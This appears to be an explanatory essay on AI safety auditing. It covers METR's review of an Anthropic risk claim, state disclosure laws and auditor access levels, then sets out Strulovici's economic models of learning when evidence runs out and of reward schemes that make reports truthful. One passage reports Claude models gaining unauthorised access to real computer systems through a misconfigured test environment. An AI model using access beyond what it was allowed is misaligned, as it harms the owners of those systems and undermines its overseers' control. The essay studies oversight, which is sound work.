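# Can Independent Auditors Learn from the Safety Evidence That AI Developers Report?

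## Who produces AI safety evidence, and what an auditor has to infer from it

In AI safety auditing, an outside person or body, called the auditor, checks a developer's evidence that its AI systems are safe and reports to the public or to a regulator. The developer is the company that builds the systems, and it also produces most of the evidence. Its staff run the evaluations, which are planned tests of what a system can do or tends to do. Its computers usually hold the logs of deployment incidents, meaning harmful or unauthorised events that an AI system causes by acting on the real world.

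Developers want their systems to look safe, whether or not they are. With little effort or penalty, a developer can publish its good results and withhold the bad ones, describe a mediocre result generously, or invent one. Economists study the general problem of how much an outsider can learn from an expert who knows more and may prefer to mislead. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

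### One claim, from a staff survey to the public

In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a report on the risks of its systems, in which it claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, checked this claim, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is detailed enough for a reader to trace the claim to its origin.

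Anthropic's tests of how well its models work unaided had mostly stopped being useful because the models scored near the top, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five of the 16 did not initially give the most reassuring answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they had meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

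Anthropic kept the follow-up messages internal but gave METR summaries of them, along with the survey questions, an internal review of the risk report and some results from monitoring its own research pace. In the correspondence, Anthropic also disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR therefore judged the published sentence inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. The public had the summary sentence and a passage about the five in the model's system card, the developer's document describing a new model and its tests.

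Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could redact sensitive details from METR's review, and because the two were still piloting the process, it could also veto the whole review. Anthropic did neither, and METR was allowed throughout to say that a review was under way, so outsiders could at least have noticed if a veto had kept it from being published.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show it, and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It reached its conclusion largely from evidence outside Anthropic's report, namely its own measurements of the model and months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research.

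### Where regulators come in

That review was a private arrangement, but state laws are starting to require developers to report to a regulator, as California's does for incidents. According to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*, developers of the most capable models must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised annual summaries, which will be based on the developers' accounts of incidents rather than on the logs, which stay with the developers.

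Sometimes an outsider is present when an incident happens. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that a few days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident from its own testing. The institute could describe what it had seen, whereas the public account of the other three incidents came from Anthropic, whose models were responsible.

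Illinois has gone further on audits. Its new law requires leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and to undergo independent audits each year. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that these audits check whether a company keeps to its own standards. An auditor could therefore give a clean result to a company that had promised little. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

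### What auditors can see, and what they take on trust

METR's access to Anthropic was better than most. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed third-party assessment as it stood at the turn of the year and found that most assessors use a model through the same public access as any customer. A few get early access, seldom more than a few weeks before release. Participation is voluntary, contracts are confidential, and the results are snapshots of systems that developers keep changing. Perhaps a few hundred people worldwide do this work full time, and they depend on developers for access and, in some cases, for money.

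Auditors can have several kinds of access to a model. With black-box access, they send it inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives a full view, including the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Brundage and colleagues use "outside-the-box" for access to training data, logs, internal documents, and "helpful-only" versions that lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The boundaries are not settled. Brundage and colleagues count a view of the model's written reasoning as grey-box access, while *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) allows it under black-box access.

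An auditor's information and time matter as much as its access to the model. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK institute and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, from black-box testing with minimal information to white-box testing with comprehensive information.

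In most cases the developer decides whether outsiders can test a model before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, though the two had worked together before. Developers also shape what assessors publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company includes summaries of outside evaluations in its system cards and supports assessors in publishing fuller reports after a confidentiality and accuracy review. One set of terms in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lets evaluators publish without approval once a model is released, but only if they tested the deployed version independently, which they could have done as customers.

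Readers of the resulting reports often cannot tell how much the auditor saw. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) graded 20 evaluation reports, some by developers and some by third parties, from 0 to 2 on how fully they disclosed the circumstances of the evaluation. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what was tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the auditors were chosen and paid. These scores measure only disclosure, so a low-scoring report could still be based on excellent testing.

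Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show such differences. Higher levels cost more, mainly because the auditor relies less on the company's claims.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still assumes | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some internal information | Company statements are largely true | Achievable, with early pilots complete | $300,000–600,000 |
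| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal documents, staff interviews | The areas sampled are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
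| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | No one has a wholly new method of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

Only AAL-1 has a track record. Brundage and colleagues say the first examples include METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. By their forecast, AAL-2 should be feasible now if auditors and developers have agreed on common methods and ways to protect trade secrets. In January, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

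An AAL-1 auditor can find a dangerous ability that shows up under standard tests, but has little chance of finding anything the company is trying to hide. An AAL-2 auditor re-runs a sample of the company's own evaluations, which can expose cherry-picked results but would probably still miss a secret training run or a careful fraud. Financial auditors distinguish error from fraud, and these two lower levels mainly catch error.

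### When a favourable report changes nothing

An auditor who cannot see everything has to infer the rest. The standard account of how to do this is Bayes' rule, a theorem for revising the probability someone gives to a statement when they see new evidence. Their probability before seeing the evidence is called the prior, and their probability afterwards is called the posterior.

Suppose that 60 of 100 developers have safe systems and 40 have unsafe ones. An auditor who knows these numbers, but not which developers are which, has a prior of 60% that any given developer's system is safe. If 90% of each group sends a glowing report, the auditor receives 54 from developers with safe systems and 36 from developers with unsafe ones. Since 54 of 90 is 60%, the auditor's posterior after reading a glowing report equals the prior. This holds however glowing the reports are, and even though the reports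 about safe systems are true.

Now suppose that only three in ten unsafe developers manage to send such a report. There are 12 of these reports in place of 36, and the posterior rises to 54 out of 66, about 82%. In general:

posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of the report if safe ÷ chance of the report if unsafe)

In the first case, the fraction in brackets is 1, so the odds stay the same. In the second, it is 3, which turns odds of 1.5 to 1 into 4.5 to 1. A signal is evidence that is more likely under one state of the world than under another, so this fraction differs from 1.

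Anthropic's survey had a problem of this kind even if everyone involved was honest. The lowest answer available for the main question was a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have chosen the same answer, so METR could not have distinguished between them. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%.

The rates in the example depend on what developers choose to report, and those choices depend on how auditors respond. Suppose auditors expect few unsafe developers to send favourable reports, and so reward those who send them. If sending a false report has no downside, the remaining unsafe developers have a reason to send one too. As they do, the 82% falls back towards 60%, until all 100 developers send the same report and a sensible auditor ignores it. This is an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no one gains by acting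 differently, given what everyone else is doing. No developer gains by sending a less favourable report, and no auditor gains by starting to believe the favourable ones. For reports to stay informative, something has to make a favourable report harder to send, or worse for the developer who sends it, when the system is unsafe.

### Three questions about any report

Three easily confused things can go wrong between a developer's evidence and an auditor's belief. One is that the report may not be truthful. Anthropic's sentence about 16 of its employees did not quite match their answers, and an outsider could tell only because the company supplied the missing fact.

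Evidence also differs in whether anyone else can gather it again. METR could measure Opus 4.6 for itself, but it could not question the five employees at the time Anthropic did. Evidence can also disappear through use, decay, destruction or lost access, a process that economists call information attrition. Charnock and colleagues argue for keeping a model available to evaluators after newer versions replace it, because outsiders can then replicate earlier results and developers cannot pick only their best runs.

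A test can be honest and repeatable and still not measure the risk that matters. Anthropic treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for the automation of all other research. METR thought this was likely correct but wanted an argument for it, and pointed out that a model could speed up AI research dangerously without automating all of it. Brundage and colleagues describe a broader problem they call an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about the thing examined but wrong about the company, for instance because the flagship product is well controlled while a riskier model runs internally.

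An auditor knows that the developer may have shaped every report to sound reassuring. Can the auditor still learn whether the system is safe, and how much does that depend on being able to gather the evidence again?

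## Why nothing is learned when the evidence can run out

In a typical doping control, officials take two samples of an athlete's blood, A and B. One laboratory tests sample A. If the result suggests doping, another laboratory tests sample B, and then no blood is left for anyone else to check. *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (Bruno Strulovici, 2020) uses this case to introduce a general result about investigators who care only about what gets reported. If their evidence can run out and they report one after another, the public may learn nothing from any of them.

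The reasoning starts with the laboratory that holds sample B. Nobody will be able to contradict this laboratory, so its report does not depend on what is in the blood. It can report doping if accusing the athlete would bring it publicity, or a clean sample if a sports body is pressing for an acquittal. If it has no preference, it has no reason to pay for the test.

The laboratory with sample A can foresee this. Its reward may depend on both reports, but the blood doesn't affect the later one, so running the test can't help it choose a report that pays more. For example, if the authorities offer both laboratories a bonus for agreeing, the laboratory with sample B can copy the earlier report, so the laboratory with sample A can write whatever it likes. Adding more laboratories that report in turn doesn't help, and neither does convicting by majority vote.

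Strulovici uses the term "mediated learning" for learning through people with special access to the facts. The seminar abstract *Mediated learning* lists auditors among these intermediaries, along with police officers and experts.

### How evidence runs out

The blood samples run out as they are used. Similarly, someone who has taken part in a psychology experiment is no longer a fresh subject for the same experiment. Evidence also decays, for instance in poor storage, and people destroy it. In 2005, a senior CIA official ordered the destruction of all the tapes showing harsh interrogations of two prisoners.

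Strulovici adds that evidence can run out for social reasons. If some researchers announce that a drug harms people, it may become politically impossible to run more trials. Patients and laboratories are still available, but researchers can no longer gather the evidence that could correct the announcement if it was false.

Several of these causes can affect the same question. Historians still disagree about who set fire to the German parliament in February 1933, an event the Nazis used to take emergency powers. The Nazis killed all but one of the stormtroopers allegedly involved and beheaded the man convicted of the arson, and the physical traces are long gone. Fritz Tobias, the leading proponent of the view that the convicted man acted alone, hid a former stormtrooper's sworn statement to the contrary until his own death. In Strulovici's view, the strongest case for Nazi involvement now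 seems to rest on that one statement.

Investigators can examine some evidence, such as a video of a crime, as many times as they like without using it up. But if someone fabricated the video, watching the same recording again may not reveal that. Laboratories can also copy a DNA sample so that later investigators have plenty to test, but every copy has the same faults as the original. Police in Germany, Austria and France once found the same woman's DNA at 40 crime scenes over fifteen years and took her for a serial killer, when in fact she worked at the factory that made their cotton swabs. Re-testing those samples would have confirmed the match each time.

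### Investigators who take turns

Strulovici's model is a game with a long, possibly endless, line of investigators who each have one turn. There is a fact to discover, such as whether an athlete took a banned substance, and a supply of signals about it. Even the investigators may not know how many signals there are.

An investigator reads all the earlier reports, then privately decides whether to search for a signal, at a cost c, or do nothing. If any signals remain, a search finds one with probability λ, and no one else can then find that signal. The investigator then publishes a report, which costs nothing to send whatever the investigator did or found. Later investigators see only the report.

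The investigator's payoff is:

payoff = V(all reports, earlier and later) − c if the investigator searched

V can be any rule that turns the full list of reports into a reward or punishment of limited size. R is the gap between the best and worst possible values of V. Strulovici calls the agent non-ethical because V doesn't depend directly on the truth. One example is a prosecutor who gains R from a conviction and nothing from an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

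So V could punish investigators whom later reports contradict, pay extra for being first to report a finding, or reward agreement with the majority. Strulovici assumes that whoever sets these rewards can enforce them perfectly, which is a favourable assumption because a real regulator may be careless or corrupt. He also showed in the 2017 draft of the paper that it makes no difference if investigators care about each other or like contradicting each other, because these preferences still depend only on reports and rewards. Keeping the order of investigators secret doesn't help either.

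Strulovici calls an equilibrium informative if at least one investigator searches with positive probability. This is a very low standard, since a one-in-a-million chance that one investigator in the line searches would meet it.

### When a search is worth its cost

The first result, Lemma 1, is that an investigator searches only if the chance that any evidence remains is at least c/R.

Suppose a search costs $50,000 and the gap between the best and worst payoff is $1 million. If no evidence remains, an investigator who searches will find nothing. One who doesn't search but files the same report will be treated the same way, because later investigators can't find anything either and see only the report. Searching can therefore raise the investigator's payoff only if evidence remains, and then by at most $1 million. If there is a 3% chance that evidence remains, the expected gain is at most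 $30,000, which is less than the search costs. Searching can be worthwhile only if the chance is at least 5%, which is $50,000 divided by $1 million.

Larger rewards lower this threshold. With $1 billion at stake, a 0.005% chance could be enough. But the rest of the argument assumes only that the threshold is above zero, which is true if rewards have any upper limit.

Reaching the threshold doesn't guarantee a search, either. In the doping case, the laboratory with sample B is certain that evidence remains, because the blood is in its refrigerator. But it has no reason to test the sample, since nobody will be able to check the result.

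### Why 1,000 signals are no better than two

Now suppose everyone knows there are exactly 1,000 signals, each good for one use. Whoever is known to hold the last one is in the position of the laboratory with sample B and won't examine it. With two left, an investigator who finds one can expect no honest check from the other, and so won't search. The same reasoning applies with three left, and at every earlier step back to the first investigator, so nobody looks for any of the 1,000 signals.

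This countdown is only a sketch. Investigators in the model usually don't know how many signals remain, because they can't see whether earlier reports came from real searches or were made up. There is also no fixed last round to count back from, since an investigator may be able to prolong the inquiry by claiming a discovery or end it by claiming to have found nothing.

Theorem 1 covers these cases. Let F^k be the chance, before anyone starts searching, that there are at least k signals (the k is a label, not a power). Strulovici proves that each F^k has a threshold above zero, which depends on the search cost, the limits on rewards and the chance λ of finding a signal. If even one F^k is below its threshold, nobody ever searches in any equilibrium.

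With exactly 1,000 signals, F^1001 is zero, which is below every positive threshold, so learning fails completely. It also fails completely with a million signals, or with an unknown number that everyone agrees can't exceed a million.

The proof is by induction: it establishes the claim for one signal, then extends it from any number of signals to the next. Lemma 1 is the starting point. Once the chance that any signal remains falls below c/R, all searching stops.

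To extend the argument from one signal to two, suppose that an investigator is willing to search when there is almost no chance that two or more signals remain. Searching can be worthwhile only if someone else is likely enough to search later, because otherwise the truth affects neither the later reports nor the reward. But each discovery uses up a signal and so tends to lower the chance that any remain. That chance can fall only a little before it drops below c/R, at which point searching stops.

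Strulovici then picks a moment when the chance is about as low as it can be with anyone still searching. It can hardly fall further without ending the inquiry, so later investigators are very unlikely to discover anything. Because people search only when they have a reasonable chance of finding something, later searches must be very unlikely too. What a search would reveal then has almost no effect on the investigator's reward, and the small remaining benefit can't cover the cost c. This contradicts the assumption that the investigator was willing to search, so the chance that two or more signals remain must also stay above some threshold for anyone to keep working.

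The same steps lead from two signals to three, and from any k to k + 1.

The difficulty is that investigators can become more optimistic about how many signals remain. One discovery may suggest that there are many more to come. Or it may contradict earlier reports and show that they were made up, in which case the signals they supposedly used up are still there. Strulovici handles this with a standard limit on how far beliefs can be expected to move. If investigators now put the chance of many remaining signals at 1 in 10,000, there is at most a 1 in 100 chance that they will ever put it as high as 1 in 100, so such surprises are too rare to make a search worthwhile.

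The induction step is a proof by contradiction, so it shows that the thresholds exist without giving their values. Only the first has a simple formula, c/R. Nobody could therefore use Theorem 1 to calculate how many independent tests of an AI system would be enough, and no number is enough if the number of tests has a known maximum.

### Evidence that nobody touches

Learning fails because investigators expect signals to become scarce, but the signals never run short because nobody collects them. Strulovici calls this virtual attrition. An outsider would find plenty of unused evidence alongside worthless reports, and might not understand how a shortage could have caused the failure.

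His example is research on human subjects. Even a large pool of possible volunteers is limited, and each volunteer can take part in a given experiment only once. This restricts replication and so weakens the incentive to report truthfully. He mentions the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which students played guards and prisoners. Philip Zimbardo, who ran it, later described telling the guards what feelings to create in the prisoners, including fear and powerlessness. This shows that a famous experiment can be weaker evidence than it seemed, though not that Zimbardo steered the guards because volunteers were scarce.

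The argument also requires the first investigator to give up because of a problem that would arise hundreds of discoveries later, and to believe that everyone else reasons the same way. Real people may not look so far ahead. Strulovici treats the theorem as a reference point and doesn't claim that mediated learning fails in practice. The theorem is useful for identifying what must be different when learning succeeds.

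Learning can fail even when the amount of evidence has no fixed maximum. Strulovici calls the problem "asymptotic scarcity" in the early draft, *Mediated truth* (2017). As investigators find more evidence, the chance that any more exists shrinks towards zero. Suppose the number of signals follows a Poisson distribution, the usual description of how many independent, rare events occur in a given period, with an average of 10. There is no upper limit, but after 50 discoveries the chance of another is about 20%, and after 100 it is about 10%. The chance keeps falling towards zero, so by the 2017 theorem the reports reveal nothing.

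The outcome can be different if the chance of finding more evidence never falls below some fixed level. Well-designed rewards can then sometimes make searching worthwhile, even if the expected number of signals is small. The average amount of evidence therefore matters less than whether investigators can foresee a point at which it will almost certainly have run out.

In the 2020 version, Strulovici replaced asymptotic scarcity with the thresholds on F^k and adopted the name information attrition. This appears to be the latest full version, and he still lists it among his working papers in a CV that includes talks scheduled for 2026.

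### Witnesses who learn for free

Lemma 1 depends on searching taking effort. Some people learn things without trying, such as a passer-by who sees a robbery or an engineer who happens to be watching a screen when an AI agent breaks into another company's network. One might expect the inquiry to succeed with their evidence.

In the extended model, witnesses receive a signal at no cost. They also have private leanings towards one report or another, which vary at random from person to person. One may dislike getting a colleague into trouble, while another may enjoy the attention. Otherwise they are like the investigators, with payoffs that depend on reports and not directly on the truth.

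If no later witness will reveal anything, a witness sends the report with the best payoff, whatever they saw. What they saw can change their report only if two reports are almost equally attractive and a later report might expose a lie. Such near-ties are uncommon because leanings vary smoothly across people. The less likely a later witness is to be informative, the closer the tie has to be.

This leads to a short calculation. Let F be the chance that another signal remains, and let ν (the Greek letter nu) be the highest probability that any witness sends an informative report when the chance is F or lower. A later witness can appear only if a signal remains, so a small F also makes later witnesses unlikely. When F is too low for paid investigators to bother, Strulovici's bound is:

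ν ≤ 2 × M² × f × R × F/(1 − F)² × ν

Here M is the number of reports a witness can choose from, and f measures how tightly the private leanings bunch together. If there are two possible reports, F is 5%, and the leanings are spread evenly over a range of width R (so f × R = 1), the bound becomes ν ≤ 0.44 × ν. No positive number satisfies this, so ν must be zero, and no witness in that position is informative.

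Theorem 3 extends this to any number of signals, again by induction. Learning fails if any F^k is below a new set of thresholds. The proof needs two extra assumptions about the supply of signals. First, the more signals people have found, the more likely it must be that none are left. Second, nothing a witness sees can suggest that the total is larger than people thought. The second assumption excludes an important kind of witness. For example, an employee who reveals that a developer has kept a complete archive of logs may show that there is far more evidence than outsiders had realised.

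It also doesn't apply to people who want the truth to be known. In an earlier abstract, *Can rules and institutions be sustained by self-interested agents?*, Strulovici (2016) pointed to the importance of whistleblowers who expose wrongdoing even though it hurts their careers or finances. In his framework, they are valuable because of their motive, and having seen something without effort isn't enough.

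### How this differs from herding

Economists already had a well-known explanation of why groups fail to learn. In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee published a model of herding, and so did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. In these models, people choose in turn, and each person has some private information and sees what earlier people chose. Suppose diners are choosing between two restaurants, and the first few all pick the same one. A newcomer who has heard good things about the other may still follow them, thinking that so many people probably know better. Once diners start doing this, their choices add no information.

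Those diners want a good meal, so they care about the truth. Their learning stops because they have already learned something from the early choices, which reflected what the first diners knew. An outsider could also learn something useful from those early choices, even if the crowd turns out to be wrong.

Strulovici's investigators learn even less. Their rewards depend on what later investigators will do, so a failure among the last investigators spreads back to the first, and the earliest reports are as uninformative as the latest. Someone who mistook this for herding might give more weight to the first few reports, but that would not help them recover the truth.

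### Four conditions that must hold together

Strulovici concludes that mediated learning fails when all of the following are true:

- The investigators don't care about the truth.
- The evidence is subject to attrition.
- No later event will reveal the truth to the public.
- The investigators report one after another.

If any one of them is false, the proof no longer applies, though that alone doesn't guarantee that anyone will learn anything.

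The condition about motives concerns what people believe about each other's motives as much as what those motives are. If everyone believes that the laboratory with sample B is honest, the authorities can hold the other laboratory to account by comparing the two results, even if the belief is wrong. An honest laboratory that nobody trusts is of little use, because readers ignore its result and the authorities can't use it to discipline anyone else.

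A small chance that a later investigator will be honest can be enough to deter an earlier one from lying, but only if the rewards and punishments can be made large enough. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a later investigator will seek and report the truth. An earlier investigator who lies risks exposure only in that 5% of cases, so the rewards and punishments have to be about twenty times as large as they would be if the later investigator were certain to be honest.

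People who trust none of the investigators have no reason to change their minds. Suppose one reader thinks an AI system is 90% likely to be safe and another thinks it is 30% likely. If both believe that every investigator is non-ethical and that the evidence is running out, by Bayes' rule each new report leaves them at 90% and 30%. Strulovici offers this as an explanation of why reasonable citizens can remain divided over a corruption case after many official statements about it.

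A later revelation also changes investigators' incentives, because they can be rewarded or penalized based on a result that no report can alter. If someone whom everybody trusted were certain to test a frozen blood sample in public ten years later, the authorities could postpone the laboratories' bonuses until then.

The condition about timing looks the easiest to break, since investigators could work at the same time without seeing each other's results, but this relies on the honesty of whoever collects and compares their reports. Monitors could watch the investigators, and other monitors could watch them, but *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) traces a weakness in this arrangement to bribes between neighbours in the chain.

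### Do developers and auditors fit the model?

The theorem applies even to biased investigators, as long as their payoffs would be the same if the facts were different but the reports were not. A company that gains R if the public verdict on its system is "safe", and nothing otherwise, meets this condition, as the prosecutor does. So does an auditor who hopes to be hired again and expects critical reports to prevent it.

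That requirement is often only partly met. A developer whose unsafe system causes serious harm may lose customers, face lawsuits or harm its own staff, whatever its reports said beforehand. Its payoff then does depend on whether the system is safe, especially if the danger would soon become obvious. The model fits better when harms are slow, hidden or hard to trace to a particular system, because the company may then expect to escape the consequences.

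Ordinary use can publicly reveal a good deal about a released product, as it did for METR with Claude Opus 4.6. It reveals much less about a model that a company uses only internally, or about what happened inside a system during a particular incident.

Checks on AI systems often happen in sequence. A developer runs its tests and writes a report, then an auditor reviews it, and a regulator may read both. A safety claim can rest on both evidence that runs out and evidence that doesn't. For example, Anthropic could collect its employees' first answers only once, but METR could still measure the model itself.

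A developer may also control the evidence, and can delete logs without reading them. Strulovici leaves such deletion out of his main model for simplicity, but notes that it would only strengthen the impossibility result. People have less reason to search when later investigators can expect to find fewer signals.

The baseline model's least realistic assumption for AI developers is that each investigator has only one turn. Major developers report on one AI model after another, sometimes several times on the same one, and they remember what they found. A developer that has secretly used up the most revealing evidence about a system knows that an auditor is unlikely to find more, while the auditor may still hope to. In the baseline model, everyone who has read the same reports starts a turn with the same beliefs about what evidence is left. If investigators can return and remember their private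 findings, each has to guess what the others know, what they think everyone else knows, and so on.

Strulovici expects attrition to do similar damage in that setting, but leaves the question to future research. His theorems therefore don't establish that a developer's repeated reports are worthless, even when the evidence behind them is limited. *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence* (Bird and Frug, 2025) studies a related problem, in which a single agent passes on new data each period and can withhold some of it but can't forge any.

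## How rewards can produce true reports when evidence can be gathered again

Checking a mathematical proof does not use it up, and physicists can measure the electron's mass as often as they like. Someone else can always examine such evidence again, so no investigator is in the position of the laboratory with sample B. Strulovici proves that, with this kind of evidence, correctly set pay can give even investigators who care nothing for the truth good reason to search for it and report it.

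Strulovici's scheme pays more for a report that goes against earlier opinion and agrees with later reports. A fixed prize for every report that agrees with the final verdict would give investigators less reason to test. If earlier reports suggested that an AI system was safe, the next investigator could write "safe" without testing anything and would probably collect the prize.

### A fair bet for anyone who guesses

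In his Proposition 1, the fact to discover has two possible values, H and L, which could stand for high and low risk. Every search costs c and finds a signal, and each signal points to the true value with the same probability, which is above one half. The signals never run out, and they are independent, so one misleading signal doesn't make the next more likely to mislead.

Investigators take turns reporting "H" or "L", and everyone uses Bayes' rule to update their belief in H after each report. Reporting stops when that belief passes an upper limit, which makes the verdict H, or a lower limit, which makes it L. A report wins if it matches the verdict and loses otherwise.

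An investigator whose report loses pays a fine, Q. One whose report wins receives:

reward = Q × (1 − p)/p

Here p is the chance that the same report would win if the investigator had invented it. The payoffs are set at fair betting odds. Someone who invents a report gains Q(1 − p)/p with probability p and loses Q with probability 1 − p, so inventing any report earns zero on average.

An investigator who has really searched has a better chance of winning, because later signals tend to agree with a real one. If that chance is p*, a real report earns on average:

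Q × (p*/p − 1)

This amount is positive whenever p* is larger than p. It grows in proportion to Q, so a large enough fine will make searching worthwhile. The investigator still doesn't care whether the verdict is true. The facts affect the investigator's pay only by affecting what later investigators will find.

However close the limits are to 0 and 1, some set of rewards and fines makes it an equilibrium for everyone to search and report truthfully until the chain stops (Proposition 1).

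### The sums for a test that is right 70% of the time

Suppose each signal is right 70% of the time and people start with a belief of 0.5. One report of "H" raises the belief to 0.7, and a second raises it to 0.845. If the chain stops when the belief reaches 0.845 or 0.155, it stops once one verdict leads by two reports, because an "H" and an "L" cancel out.

The lead behaves like a gambler's money, which makes the chances of winning easy to calculate. Lecture notes on the *Gambler’s Ruin Problem* consider someone who starts with i dollars and wins each one-dollar bet with probability a. The chance of reaching N dollars before going broke is:

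(1 − r^i)/(1 − r^N), where r = (1 − a)/a

After a first report of "H", the verdict will be H if the chain moves one more step toward H before it falls back three, and L otherwise. This is equivalent to a gambler with $3 trying to reach $4 before going broke. If H is true, later investigators report "H" 70% of the time, and the formula gives a 0.953 chance that the verdict is H. If L is true, they report "H" 30% of the time, and the chance of an H verdict is 0.409.

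Someone who invented the "H" has learned nothing and still thinks that H and L are equally likely, so the invented report wins with probability 0.5 × 0.953 + 0.5 × 0.409 = 0.681. Someone who found a real H signal puts the chance of H at 70%, so the real report wins with probability 0.7 × 0.953 + 0.3 × 0.409 = 0.790.

With p at 0.681, the reward is 0.468Q. A real report then earns 0.790 × 0.468Q − 0.210Q = 0.16Q on average, so the fine Q must be at least 6.25c to cover the search cost c. If a search costs $50,000, the fine must be at least $312,500 and the reward at least about $146,000. The same figures apply to a first report of "L".

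Investigators also have no reason to search and then lie. Someone who finds an H signal and reports "L" loses 0.16Q on average.

The second investigator faces different odds. If the first reported "H", the belief is now 0.7, and a second "H" would end the chain. That report is certain to win whether or not anyone searched, so its reward is zero.

| Belief in H before the report | Report | Chance of winning if invented | Chance of winning if real | Reward for winning |
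|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | "H" or "L" | 0.681 | 0.790 | 0.468Q |
| 0.7 | "H" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | "L" | 0.362 | 0.500 | 1.762Q |

Only the surprising report, "L", can earn a reward. Someone who invents an "L" still believes that H is more likely, so they expect to win with probability 0.362. Finding a real L signal moves that belief back to 0.5, so someone who reports one expects to win half the time. With a reward of 1.762Q, a true "L" report earns 0.381Q on average.

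At this stage, a search finds an L signal 42% of the time, so before looking, the investigator can expect to earn 0.42 × 0.381Q, or again 0.16Q. Most searches will confirm the first report and earn nothing, leaving the investigator with a loss, but the occasional large reward makes up for these losses.

Like the doping case, this chain has a last investigator. But the laboratory with sample B knew before testing the blood that nobody would check its report, while the second investigator here can't know whether the chain will end until the search is over. Finding H will end it, and finding L will bring in others to check. Under Strulovici's scheme, the chain in this example stops after about three and a half reports on average, so the investigators use very little evidence. The supply of evidence still has to be unlimited because the chain could run to any length.

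### What accuracy and certainty cost

This scheme needs larger fines when tests are noisier. In the example, honest work earns (2a − 1)² × Q, where a is the accuracy of each signal. At 90% accuracy, the fine needs to be only about 1.6c. At 60%, it has to be 25c, or $1.25 million for a $50,000 test, because someone who gets a weak signal can infer little about what others will find.

The verdict in the example is wrong about 15% of the time. Letting the chain run until one side leads by four reports cuts that to 3.3% and raises the average length to about nine reports. The smallest workable fine falls to about 2.9c, because a longer chain separates real reports from invented ones more reliably. But the rewards for surprising reports increase. Someone who reports "L" when the belief in H is already 0.927, and wins, must receive about 43c. The gap between the best and worst payoffs grows from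 about 17c to about 45c.

In the original example, an honest first investigator has a 21% chance of paying the fine even after doing everything right. Strulovici's investigators care only about their average payoff, but a small auditing firm might refuse work with a one-in-five risk of a $312,500 penalty.

The organiser can avoid fines by adding the same amount to every payoff, which doesn't change anyone's choices. For instance, it could pay each investigator $312,500 in advance and take it back from the losers. An honest $50,000 test would then cost the organiser an average of $362,500, and even an investigator who invented a report would receive $312,500 on average.

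### When more evidence is likely but not certain

The supply of signals doesn't have to be endless. Theorem 2 covers cases in which F^k, the chance that there are at least k signals, shrinks geometrically, so each F^k is the same fraction of the one before. If the fraction is 90%, then however many signals people have already found, there is a 90% chance that there is another to find.

Suppose that there is certain to be at least one signal and that the fraction is 90%. The average supply is then 10 signals, and the chance of having 100 or more is only about 3 in 100,000. But if investigators did find 99, the chance of another would still be 90%, so learning is possible. It was impossible with the Poisson supply in the previous section, which also averaged about 10 signals, because the chance of another kept falling towards zero.

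Strulovici proves that for any fraction above zero, there are costs and rewards that allow an informative equilibrium. The chain now also stops if an investigator reports finding nothing, and that investigator earns nothing, so skipping the search and claiming to have found nothing is no better for the investigator than inventing a signal.

Some chains now break off before reaching a verdict, and then the earlier investigators get nothing either. The organiser has to raise all the payments to make up for this. If the chance of getting each further signal is 90%, about a fifth of the chains in the two-report example break off, and the minimum fine rises from 6.25c to about 10.8c.

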